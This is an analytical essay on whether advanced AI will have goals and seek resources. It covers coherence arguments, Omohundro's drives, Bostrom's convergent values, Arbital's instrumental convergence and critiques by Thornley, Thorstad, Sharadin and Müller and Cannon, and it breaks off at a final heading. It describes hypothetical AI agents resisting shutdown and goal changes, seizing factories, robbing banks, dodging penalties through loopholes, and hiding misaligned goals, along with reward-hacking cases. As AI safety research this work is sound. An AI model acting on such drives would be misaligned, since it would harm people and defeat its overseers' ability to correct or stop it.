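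In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 version with morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, a dollar more than the ordinary membership. If the program simply prefers better memberships and saving money, but weighs the two inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an onlooker could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. The program and its makers then have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and a rival program without it would have an advantage.

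Grace guesses that changes like this usually leave a system with roughly the same goals, which it pursues with less waste. A program that values money and memberships will probably come to pursue them more effectively, and is very unlikely to end up valuing one particular series of twitches instead. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly suggests that competition may over time favour agents that can be modelled well as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them to do so.

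This makes the argument defensible as a claim about tendencies, though Grace is cautious about how much it shows. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent. The pressure may not apply to a system that starts with nothing like preferences, although its makers might still want to correct behaviour that wasted their money. The gym program already had preferences about money before it had any reason to make them consistent. Grace's argument therefore explains how weak goals might become stronger much better than it explains where a system would get goals in the first place.

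### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results cited under that name and finds that none of them establishes the claim the argument needs, that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something it considers worse. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. The "Dutch book" results do, but they concern beliefs and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness.

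Completeness says that an agent offered two things either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This can seem obvious, because the agent has to take one or the other, but Thornley replies that there can also be a gap, where the agent has no preference but isn't indifferent. Suppose someone is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because the two things are too different to compare so finely.

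People like her are vulnerable to a money pump. She could have the egg and a dollar, but she swaps them for the album, since she does not prefer them to it. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, since she does not prefer the album to that. She ends up with only the egg, though she prefers the egg and the dollar.

But her preferences don't require her to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes strictly less than something she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and never requires it to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from its later choices to earlier ones. She avoids the loss but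 still has a gap in her preferences, so she is not an expected-utility maximiser.

Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but the money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness. Gustafsson also uses them to show what rationality requires, not what an AI system will do. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

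Thornley's objection removes a reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show that other agents would be harmless. An agent with a few gaps in its preferences could want money just as much as one with complete preferences, if money would help with most of the things it does rank.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, rejects all three claims that, according to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, would together let us predict how AI will behave: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do. Thornley's policy directly challenges the claim that only maximisers are safe from exploitation, and Shah's robot shows how little we can predict from knowing only that something maximises utility.

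An AI may remain open to some exploitation because perfect consistency takes a lot of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ sequences to consider, even if nothing unexpected happens. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Bales for the point that acting as a maximiser can have large downsides and limited benefits. A system may do better to lose a cent now and then than to spend a dollar's worth of electricity on preventing every such loss.

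### Why people might build agents anyway

Some writers argue, more practically, that capable AI will have goals because people will want it to. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools. An agent can act on its own, so it can work faster than a tool, which gives advice and waits for somebody to act on it. Branwen also argued that agents will think better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

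A system that decides what to calculate next blurs the line between tools and agents, because it is pursuing a kind of goal. That goal may be only to answer the current question, but computing time is a resource, and such a system would have some use for more of it.

Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure from the employer's side. Human feedback is slow and expensive, both during training and in later supervision, so developers have a constant reason to use less of it. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 replies to customers an hour and a person can check 50. A company that checks every reply needs 20 checkers. A rival that sends the replies unchecked needs none and can charge less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this to the whole economy. As AI systems come to do far more than people can afford to verify, it becomes "privately rational" to deploy them unverified, because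 the firm gets the output while other people bear much of the harm from hidden errors.

Genewein and colleagues hold that high ability is in theory separable from agency, and that AI may not strictly need an agentic design to outperform people. But they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents. Tarsney similarly thinks we will probably *choose* to create more and more agentic systems because they can replace human labour.

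All of this is a quite convincing prediction about what people will build. It would remain a prediction even if every company came to prefer agents, because most definitions of AGI would still include a slow, unprofitable tool that could do everything an educated adult can do. Regulation can also override economic pressure. For example, airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two.

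Joe Carlsmith, whose argument for AI risk starts from agentic systems, also treats ability and agency as separate. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is about systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
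- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment.

Carlsmith lists planning separately from advanced capability, which would be unnecessary if the capability guaranteed the planning. He gives three reasons to expect planning: agents are useful, the most effective training methods may tend to produce them, and agency may be a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The third reason is closest to the idea that ability brings goals with it, but Carlsmith says only that this may happen. Advanced capability also differs from AGI, since a system could excel at military strategy, persuasion and engineering but be unable to follow a film.

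### Designs without goals of their own

Researchers have proposed several ways to get the benefits of very capable AI without building an agent that pursues its own goals. If even one of these designs could match humans at every cognitive task, AGI would not entail agency.

An *oracle* only answers questions. The bakery planner is a modest example, but an oracle could also give superhuman answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a related system called *Scientist AI*, which would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with a measure of its uncertainty. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, such a system would not act to influence its surroundings, or would at least be less goal-directed than an ordinary agent.

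Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many separate services. One might design circuits, another test the designs and a third translate the manual, each with a limited task and a limited budget. Together they could do everything people can do, including develop new services, without any single system having plans of its own. Whether such a collection counts as *an* AGI depends on how strictly one reads "system" in the definition.

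*Myopic*, or short-horizon, systems act only for immediate results. If spending $100 today on advertising would bring in $300 next month, a system that counts only today's takings will keep the $100. Gathering resources is usually an investment of this kind, so Genewein and colleagues think that myopic systems could avoid the tendency to gather them "at least to some degree". However, such systems might be hopeless at long projects. A supervisor could compensate by rewarding each step according to how promising it looks, but the foresight would then come from the supervisor, so the system could plan no further ahead than the supervisor can.

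The oracle is the cleanest of these designs, but it faces a well-known objection. Genewein and colleagues point out that if the world continues from one question to the next, an oracle is really an agent whose actions are text. Its powers are limited, but its answers affect the world. Even if its only goal is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer its users towards easier questions.

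Suppose an oracle must forecast whether a bank will still be open on Friday. If it publishes "open", depositors stay calm and the bank has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it publishes "closed", they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. An oracle that picks whichever forecast is more likely to come true will publish "closed" and ruin the bank, though it has no wish to harm it.

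The incentive affects the answer only if the oracle chooses between forecasts by considering what each would bring about. A system that estimated the bank's chances from the bank's accounts and reported the result would not do this. If trainers scored a system only on old records, it would get no reward for influencing events, since its answers couldn't change those records. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke have proposed another remedy, scoring the oracle only when nobody gets to read its answer. The answer then can't affect what happens, so manipulation earns no reward.

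It may be hard to make sure that a real system works in one of these ways, and calling a system an oracle doesn't make it safe. But a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions is logically possible. Under definitions that test only cognitive ability, such a predictor could be an AGI that does not seek resources.

### What AI researchers believe

Experts disagree about whether future AI will have goals of its own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses to a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, about two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering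 and mathematics, a demanding standard that does not mention goals.

Of those who answered, 37 per cent agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average rating for the first statement was 3.50 among people in industry, 3.09 among academics and 2.57 among safety researchers.

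Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" also tended to believe that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives to emerge and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. That is a fairly weak link, so many respondents presumably held a mixture of the two outlooks.

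Most of Field's respondents did not know much about instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it. A further 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 29 per cent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

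Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, where they could hardly have avoided the term. The response rate was roughly 10 per cent, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Field warns that surveys of this kind can go out of date within a few years, and many more people have used AI agents since this one appeared in February 2025.

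The survey also asked what future AI *will* be like, so the answers bear on default tendencies and not on entailment.

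## The argument that agents with goals will want resources

An early argument that an AI system with goals would want resources is a thought experiment that people usually credit to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. A machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers to help it find the answer. The attribution is somewhat uncertain, since the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. In that entry's version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process.

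Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He worked on it with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed the next day that it is correct. The problem evidently didn't need a planet's worth of computers. But Minsky's point was about a machine with one goal and the power to take whatever would help, and a harder problem would illustrate it just as well.

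### Omohundro's drives

It is natural to think that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this is a mistake, and that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will have certain drives unless their designers are careful. His main example is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players, and the argument about resources then goes like this:

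1. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.
2. With more of either, it would expect to win more games.
3. It therefore adopts getting computing power and money as instrumental goals.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it will do these things if they are the best way to get what it needs.

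Step 4 introduces the harm. A robot could follow the first three steps and get its resources by taking a job. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others starts with trade and goes on to manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

He derives the other drives in the same way. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If somebody changed its goal to include draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Better algorithms would help it in every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself as soon as possible.

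In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk about the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. "Any design" therefore means any design that has a goal. His argument applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or from logical rules, but it doesn't cover an oracle that only estimates and reports.

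He uses "drive" to mean only a default tendency, which something else can counteract. A chess robot that cares about people and leaves their money alone is consistent with his argument, because its concern for people counteracts the drive. The argument therefore cannot show that every agent with a goal will seek resources.

Omohundro is pessimistic about using barriers to counteract the drives. If engineers locked a system out of its own code, he argues, it would try to get around the lock, and if they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another machine to do the work instead. He is more hopeful about changing what the system wants, by including "prosocial terms" in its goals, and about laws and enforcement like those that keep most human sociopaths from causing harm.

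Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a conditional. If an agent wants to be good at chess and extra resources would improve its play, it should try to get them. The conditional is hard to dispute for an agent that cares only about chess. For an agent that also cares about other things, the conditional shows at most that it has a reason to get more resources, which its other reasons may outweigh.

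### Why resources are useful for most goals

Bostrom's five convergent values are much the same as Omohundro's drives. Acquiring resources is one of the five, and the other four give an agent more uses for resources. A machine that wants to survive can use spare parts and backup copies, one that wants to think better can use more computers, and one that wants better technology needs laboratories and materials.

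Matter and energy are useful for most goals because an agent with good enough technology can turn them into almost anything. Computing power is nearly as widely useful, since almost any plan benefits from more thought. Money is useful because people accept it, so it would help an AGI that had to buy its electricity from humans but would be worthless to one that had conquered them.

People often want far more than they need to live on. Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives, such as status and friendship, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with enough computers to run its own mind. It could use extra resources to run faster and for longer, keep backups, build defences, or create new lives and civilisations, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet.

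Getting the extra resources might also take very little effort. Bostrom imagines a spacecraft that lands on a distant planet, builds copies of itself and sends them on. The agent would need to build and launch only one successful craft, because the copies would keep spreading on their own. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to collect matter from other stars, because it could use the matter to protect that planet and work out better ways of running it.

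This part of Bostrom's argument concerns a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious opposition. He says that agents without a singleton's technology may often find it not worth investing anything in more resources, and that the same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors. An AGI at roughly human level would, at least at first, lack that technology and have such competitors. It might find that another data centre would be useful but not worth the cost.

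### A more careful version

Omohundro and Bostrom both move quickly from "resources would help" to "agents will want them". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, is more careful about this step. It points out that a strategy can help with a goal and still be a poor choice. For example, if you want to get to San Francisco, paying somebody $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than not getting there, but paying somebody else $400 is better still. To show that agents will tend to choose a strategy, one has to show that it usually beats the alternatives, not just doing nothing.

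The article therefore divides all possible strategies into two groups: those that involve getting more resources and those that don't. Getting resources is convergent if, for most goals, the best strategy falls in the first group. More specific strategies are less likely to pass this test. "Acquire resources" may well pass, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably doesn't, since there are usually better ways to get them.

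An agent will use every bit of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule. Arbital applies this test to four superintelligences. One wants to make paperclips, another to make diamonds, a third to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible, and the fourth to build a happy civilisation across many galaxies. All four seem to meet the condition. More energy means more paperclips, more diamonds and more happy people, and the third machine could use it to build a stronger fortress around the button.

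To define "most" goals, Arbital suggests taking all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keeping those that could serve as workable descriptions of a goal, and asking whether at least 90 per cent of them favour the strategy. Nobody has done the count. The article relies on the claim looking right "in an intuitive sense", and it calls the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary. Most possible goals are also not the same as most goals that AI systems will have, since developers don't pick goals by drawing short programs at random. If they mostly gave their systems modest goals, resource-seeking could be the best strategy for nearly every possible goal and still be rare in practice.

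Arbital describes convergence as a claim about "a default or a majority of cases", not a universal law or a forecast. Developers might succeed in building an AGI that doesn't try to acquire as many resources as possible, but this would take deliberate effort. If that effort failed, the AGI would by default try to acquire as much as it could.

In this argument, agents seek resources as a means to their goals, so they need no separate desire for resources. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane acquired a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its steel, at least not until the factory had made all the clips it was going to make.

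### The premises beyond cognitive ability

An AGI would be clever enough to follow all this reasoning. For the reasoning to lead it to seek resources, however, several other things have to be true, and cognitive ability doesn't guarantee any of them:

1. *It has a final goal about the outside world.* Omohundro mentions a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its internal win counter as large as possible. It could simply increase the number and never play. It might still want to protect the counter, but it would have no use for chess tutors.
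2. *More resources always serve that goal better.* They don't if the goal is to leave a particular forest exactly as it is and nothing threatens the forest.
3. *It cares about results far enough ahead.* Gathering resources usually costs something now and pays off later, so a short-horizon system may not bother.
4. *It chooses actions for their consequences.* A system that followed a fixed procedure would not depart from it to get more computing power, even if it could explain exactly why more would help.
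5. *Resources are available and cheap enough.* If other agents already own everything and guard it well, trying to take it may be a waste of effort.
6. *It has no other value that outweighs the gain.* In Arbital's example, somebody who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, and it is irrelevant that most other possible goals would favour cutting it down.

If all six premises hold, it is very hard to see how a competent agent could fail to seek resources, but that is because the premises already contain most of the conclusion. Similar behaviour could also arise without all six. Arbital notes that if programmers kept adding computing power and the system then did better, training might reinforce whatever the system had done to get that power. The system could end up seeking computing power out of something like habit, without choosing it for its consequences.

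The third premise can be misleading, because an agent may care much less about the future than about the present and still expand without limit. Suppose a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 3 units ten years later. An agent that divides the value of a payoff by 1.05 for every year it has to wait values the return at about 1.84 units, so it launches the probe. An agent that divides by 1.15 values the return at about 0.74 units, so it does not. Bostrom argues that the more patient agent will keep launching probes, because later launches delay the use of resources as well as the returns. The agent today places almost no value on what a probe launched in 100 million years would bring back, but it also places almost no value on the resources that probe would use, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

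### One hundred paperclips

The second premise, that more resources are always better, can hold even for an agent with a goal it can finish. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make exactly 100 paperclips. It gets a value of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of a plan is the plan's chance of success. With the factory it already has, that chance is 0.990. If it seizes another factory, it can use the extra machines to check and replace faulty clips, and the chance rises to 0.999.

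If seizing the other factory has no downside for the agent, it will do so, for a gain of 0.009. Suppose its designers add a penalty for seizing factories, equal to 0.02 of full success. Seizing it is then worth 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979, which is less than 0.990, so the agent leaves the other factory alone. Any penalty above 0.009 would have the same effect.

Another agent values every clip at 0.01 and wants as many as it can get. For this agent too, 100 clips are worth 1, but each further clip adds another 0.01. If each factory can make 1,000 clips, one factory is worth 10 to it and two are worth 20.

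| Agent's goal | Keeps to one factory | Seizes another, no penalty | Seizes another, penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 clips | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| As many clips as possible | 10 | 20 | 19.98 |

The same penalty makes no difference to the agent that wants as many clips as possible. To stop it, the designers would need a penalty of more than 10, and a larger one if the factories became more productive. The 100-clip agent can never gain more than 0.01, because its chance of success can't go above 1, so a penalty slightly larger than that would stop it from seizing factories, however many it could take.

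The deterrent can also come from someone other than the agent's designers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the police will catch the agent seizing the factory and switch it off before it has made any clips. The 100-clip agent's chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, so it is better off obeying the law even though it has no respect for the law. The other agent expects 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is still far more than 10. It would take the risk unless the chance of getting caught were above 50 per cent, while a chance of about 1 per cent would deter the 100-clip agent.

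### Why a bounded goal is not enough

A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how well an agent can do at it. The 100-clip agent has a bounded goal and still seizes the factory when it has no reason not to. Bostrom makes this point with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. It can then check again in case it made a mistake. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no alternative has a higher expected value.

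The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real task with the same structure. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), independent mathematicians ran several Lean proof-checkers on the proof, and it could now be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That satisfied the mathematicians, but an agent that cared only about being right could always build another checker.

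Bostrom's reply holds only if the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Suppose a third factory would raise the 100-clip agent's chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. If each seizure had a drawback that the agent considered as bad as losing 0.001 of that chance, it would seize the second factory but not the third. A superintelligence with self-copying spacecraft might give up so little to get more resources that it would hardly ever stop. An AGI that had to pay for its own electricity would stop much sooner. It might also stop if it was content with a 99 per cent chance of success and didn't insist on the best option.

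Arbital treats an agent that uses few resources as a special case. An agent would probably acquire only the minimum it needed if it could achieve its goals within a limited region of space and time and with limited effort, and if it also lost value for having a large effect on the world. A ceiling on value is not enough by itself. The button machine's chance of keeping the button pressed can never go above 1, but the machine would still use up another star to raise that chance from 0.999 to 0.9999.

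The penalty has to apply to the right actions. In the example, it applies only to seizing factories, so the agent might trick the owner into lending it the factory, or build a second machine to seize it. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When designers rule out an agent's preferred plan, the agent may switch to the most similar plan they forgot to rule out. For instance, an agent whose goals require it to have an off-switch might build other agents that don't have one.

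A penalty on all the agent's effects, however it causes them, would close these loopholes, but making 100 paperclips also has effects, since it uses wire and electricity. If the penalty for that exceeded 0.990, the agent would do best to make nothing. The penalty for taking over a factory must exceed the penalty for ordinary work by at least 0.009. Designers could meet both conditions with a wide range of penalties, provided they can find a measure of impact that reliably distinguishes taking over a factory from ordinary work.

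## Why an agent might not pursue what would be useful to it

In the factory example, the agent that wanted 100 paperclips left the other factory alone only when a penalty or the police made seizing it not worthwhile. Most people would not even make that calculation, because they care about more than what the factory would get them. Thorstad bases his main objection to instrumental convergence on this. He would not rob a bank, even though the money would be useful, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he is not willing to abandon them, even for a large gain.

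An agent may have several goals, and what helps with one may damage another. Goal Realization, which is about what would be useful, can therefore be true while Goal Pursuit, which is about what agents will do, is false. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish. Thorstad thinks most people find world domination unappealing, even leaving aside their poor chances of achieving it. An argument for catastrophe must show both that an AI would find power useful and that it would care so little about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment as a consequence.

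Thorstad criticizes Carlsmith's argument for AI risk, which has six premises. Writers use instrumental convergence to defend two of them. They support *Power-Seeking*, the premise that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. They support *Alignment Difficulty*, the premise that aligned agents will be much harder to build, by arguing that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable. Thorstad replies that the argument's later step, to the full disempowerment of humanity, needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the leading arguments for it, including the mathematical ones, fail.

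A defender of Carlsmith could answer that the argument needs less than this. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range" of agents, whereas Power-Seeking requires only that some misaligned agents seek power. A few power-seeking systems might be enough if they were very capable and the better-behaved systems could not stop them.

### How wrong an AI's values would have to be

Almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which its makers would not want but nobody would worry about. Misalignment has to be much worse to lead to catastrophe, and Thorstad describes two ways it could be. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity. Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm, which he calls "rapid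 swamping".

Training might produce such values by *reward misspecification*, where trainers reward something that is only roughly what they want. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a future machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. In a real and milder case, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view put a bucket over its head. In another, trainers who wanted a red Lego brick on top of a blue one rewarded a system for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red brick upside down.

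*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different fault, in which the reward may be right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations it meets during training. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that both faults will occur and that some will escape detection, since advanced systems are hard to interpret and a misaligned one may have reason to hide its goals. He doubts that the faults will become catastrophic. The bucket and keys examples come from very simple systems, whereas a language model is trained on text about nearly every area of human life and can interpret a request for a cure as people intend it. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its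 research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as training covers a wider range of situations.

The conversation with GPT-4o is a fair answer to Russell's example of a machine that takes an instruction far too literally, but it is weaker evidence about motives. A model that describes the right action in conversation may do something else when carrying out a task, just as a swindler may understand exactly what his victims want and still cheat them.

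Another reply is that a small error in an AI's values may do more harm in a more capable system. One participant in a LessWrong discussion about whether AI would preserve its goals argued that if people get an AI's values even slightly wrong, a powerful one would probably conclude that it could serve those values better with more power, and would ultimately take over. Thorstad's own definition of swamping helps show how this could happen, because that definition depends on what the agent can achieve.

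Suppose the tea-loving system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1 billion, and each extra cup of green tea as a gain of 0.001. While it can produce at most a billion extra cups, it can gain at most 1 million from tea, so it has no reason to harm anyone. If it later becomes able to produce 10 trillion extra cups, they are worth 10 billion to it, and it would disempower humanity to get them, even though its values haven't changed.

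The example works only if the value of tea has no upper limit and the system is willing to trade human freedom for tea at some rate. Many people would not kill a stranger for any number of cups. If training gave AI systems values like that, greater capability would not override them. Tarsney, who defends part of the case for instrumental convergence, thinks it unclear how hard it will be to remove undesirable tendencies reliably. He argues more modestly that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular values, so before deploying a new agent, people should not be extremely confident that they have removed its tendency to seek power.

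### Useful compared with what?

Even the claim that resources are useful to an agent depends on how usefulness is defined. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it above some baseline, but philosophers have had trouble finding a baseline that works.

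One way to judge whether an action is useful to an agent is to compare its chance of success with what the chance would be if the agent did nothing. Sharadin imagines an academic called Artie who is certain to get a job at Princeton unless he does something to follow up his application. Doing nothing is then the only way to get the job, but this comparison can't count it as useful, because it doesn't raise his chance above what it would be if he did nothing.

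Another possible baseline is the chance of success immediately before the action. Artie, now trying for tenure, has a 95 per cent chance if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his chance before he decides is about 91 per cent. On this account, publishing occasionally would count as working against tenure, because it lowers his chance from 91 to 75 per cent. That seems absurd, since he has a far better chance if he publishes occasionally than if he never publishes.

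Sharadin's solution is to compare two actions. Doing $A$ rather than $B$ promotes a goal $G$ if

$$\Pr(G \mid A) > \Pr(G \mid B)$$

where $\Pr(G \mid A)$ is the chance of achieving the goal if the agent does $A$. Publishing now and then promotes tenure when compared with publishing nothing, and fails to when compared with publishing regularly.

The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without an alternative to compare it with. Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of passing an exam if she does nothing, 90 per cent if she buys the textbook, and 60 per cent if she buys the whole bookshop, because the negotiations would take time away from revision. Buying the bookshop promotes passing compared with doing nothing, but hinders it compared with buying the textbook. Sharadin concludes that the existing accounts of promotion do not support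 Bostrom's alarming conclusion. He adds that even if agents do have reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources, those reasons are probably very weak.

Arbital's version of the thesis largely avoids this problem because it compares the best strategy that involves gathering resources with the best one that doesn't. For a great many goals, a superintelligence that could get another star's worth of energy with almost no effort might well do better with it. Sharadin's objection has more force against the looser argument that agents will want as many resources as possible because resources are useful. It also matters more for a human-level AGI, which would have to spend time and money getting resources, as the student would. Weak reasons are still enough when nothing opposes them, as when the 100-clip agent seized a factory for a gain of 0.009.

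### A mind that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a superintelligent machine should be able to question why it pursues its goal, as a person might after years of making paperclips. They reduce the standard case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like a human's but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has.

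To illustrate this, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a system works out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It never seems to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the system would have the first kind of thought but not the second. A system that can reason about its electricity supply should also be able to ask whether winning matters. People often do this. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

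Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have all of these thoughts and reject some of them. An agent can consider an idea without being able to conclude that it is true, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is green cheese. The Go player's only standard for "better" is "leads to more wins at Go", so it will correctly conclude that keeping promises is not better in itself.

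An agent would also have to judge any change of goals by the goals it already has. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It still cares only about paperclips, so it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which is usually its current one. Häggström thinks that a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goals, that nobody knows how often it would, and that it would rarely change them as a result.

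The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal must have been to maximise paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. This answer is consistent, but it makes it partly a matter of definition that a paperclip maximiser keeps its goal. Häggström admits that the answer is somewhat circular because it assumes that fixed goals of this kind are possible. It also leaves open whether a real AGI would have a fixed goal or, as many people seem to, one that it would give up for something worthier.

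Müller and Cannon's objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that AGI would pursue its first goal to the end, but it does much less to show that AGI would be safe. Häggström points out that intelligence alone would lead every machine to behave well only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if all three held, the correct morality might not favour humans. Bostrom has considered the possibility that it would require turning as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure. The matter converted could include human brains, which are not very efficient at producing pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

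### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

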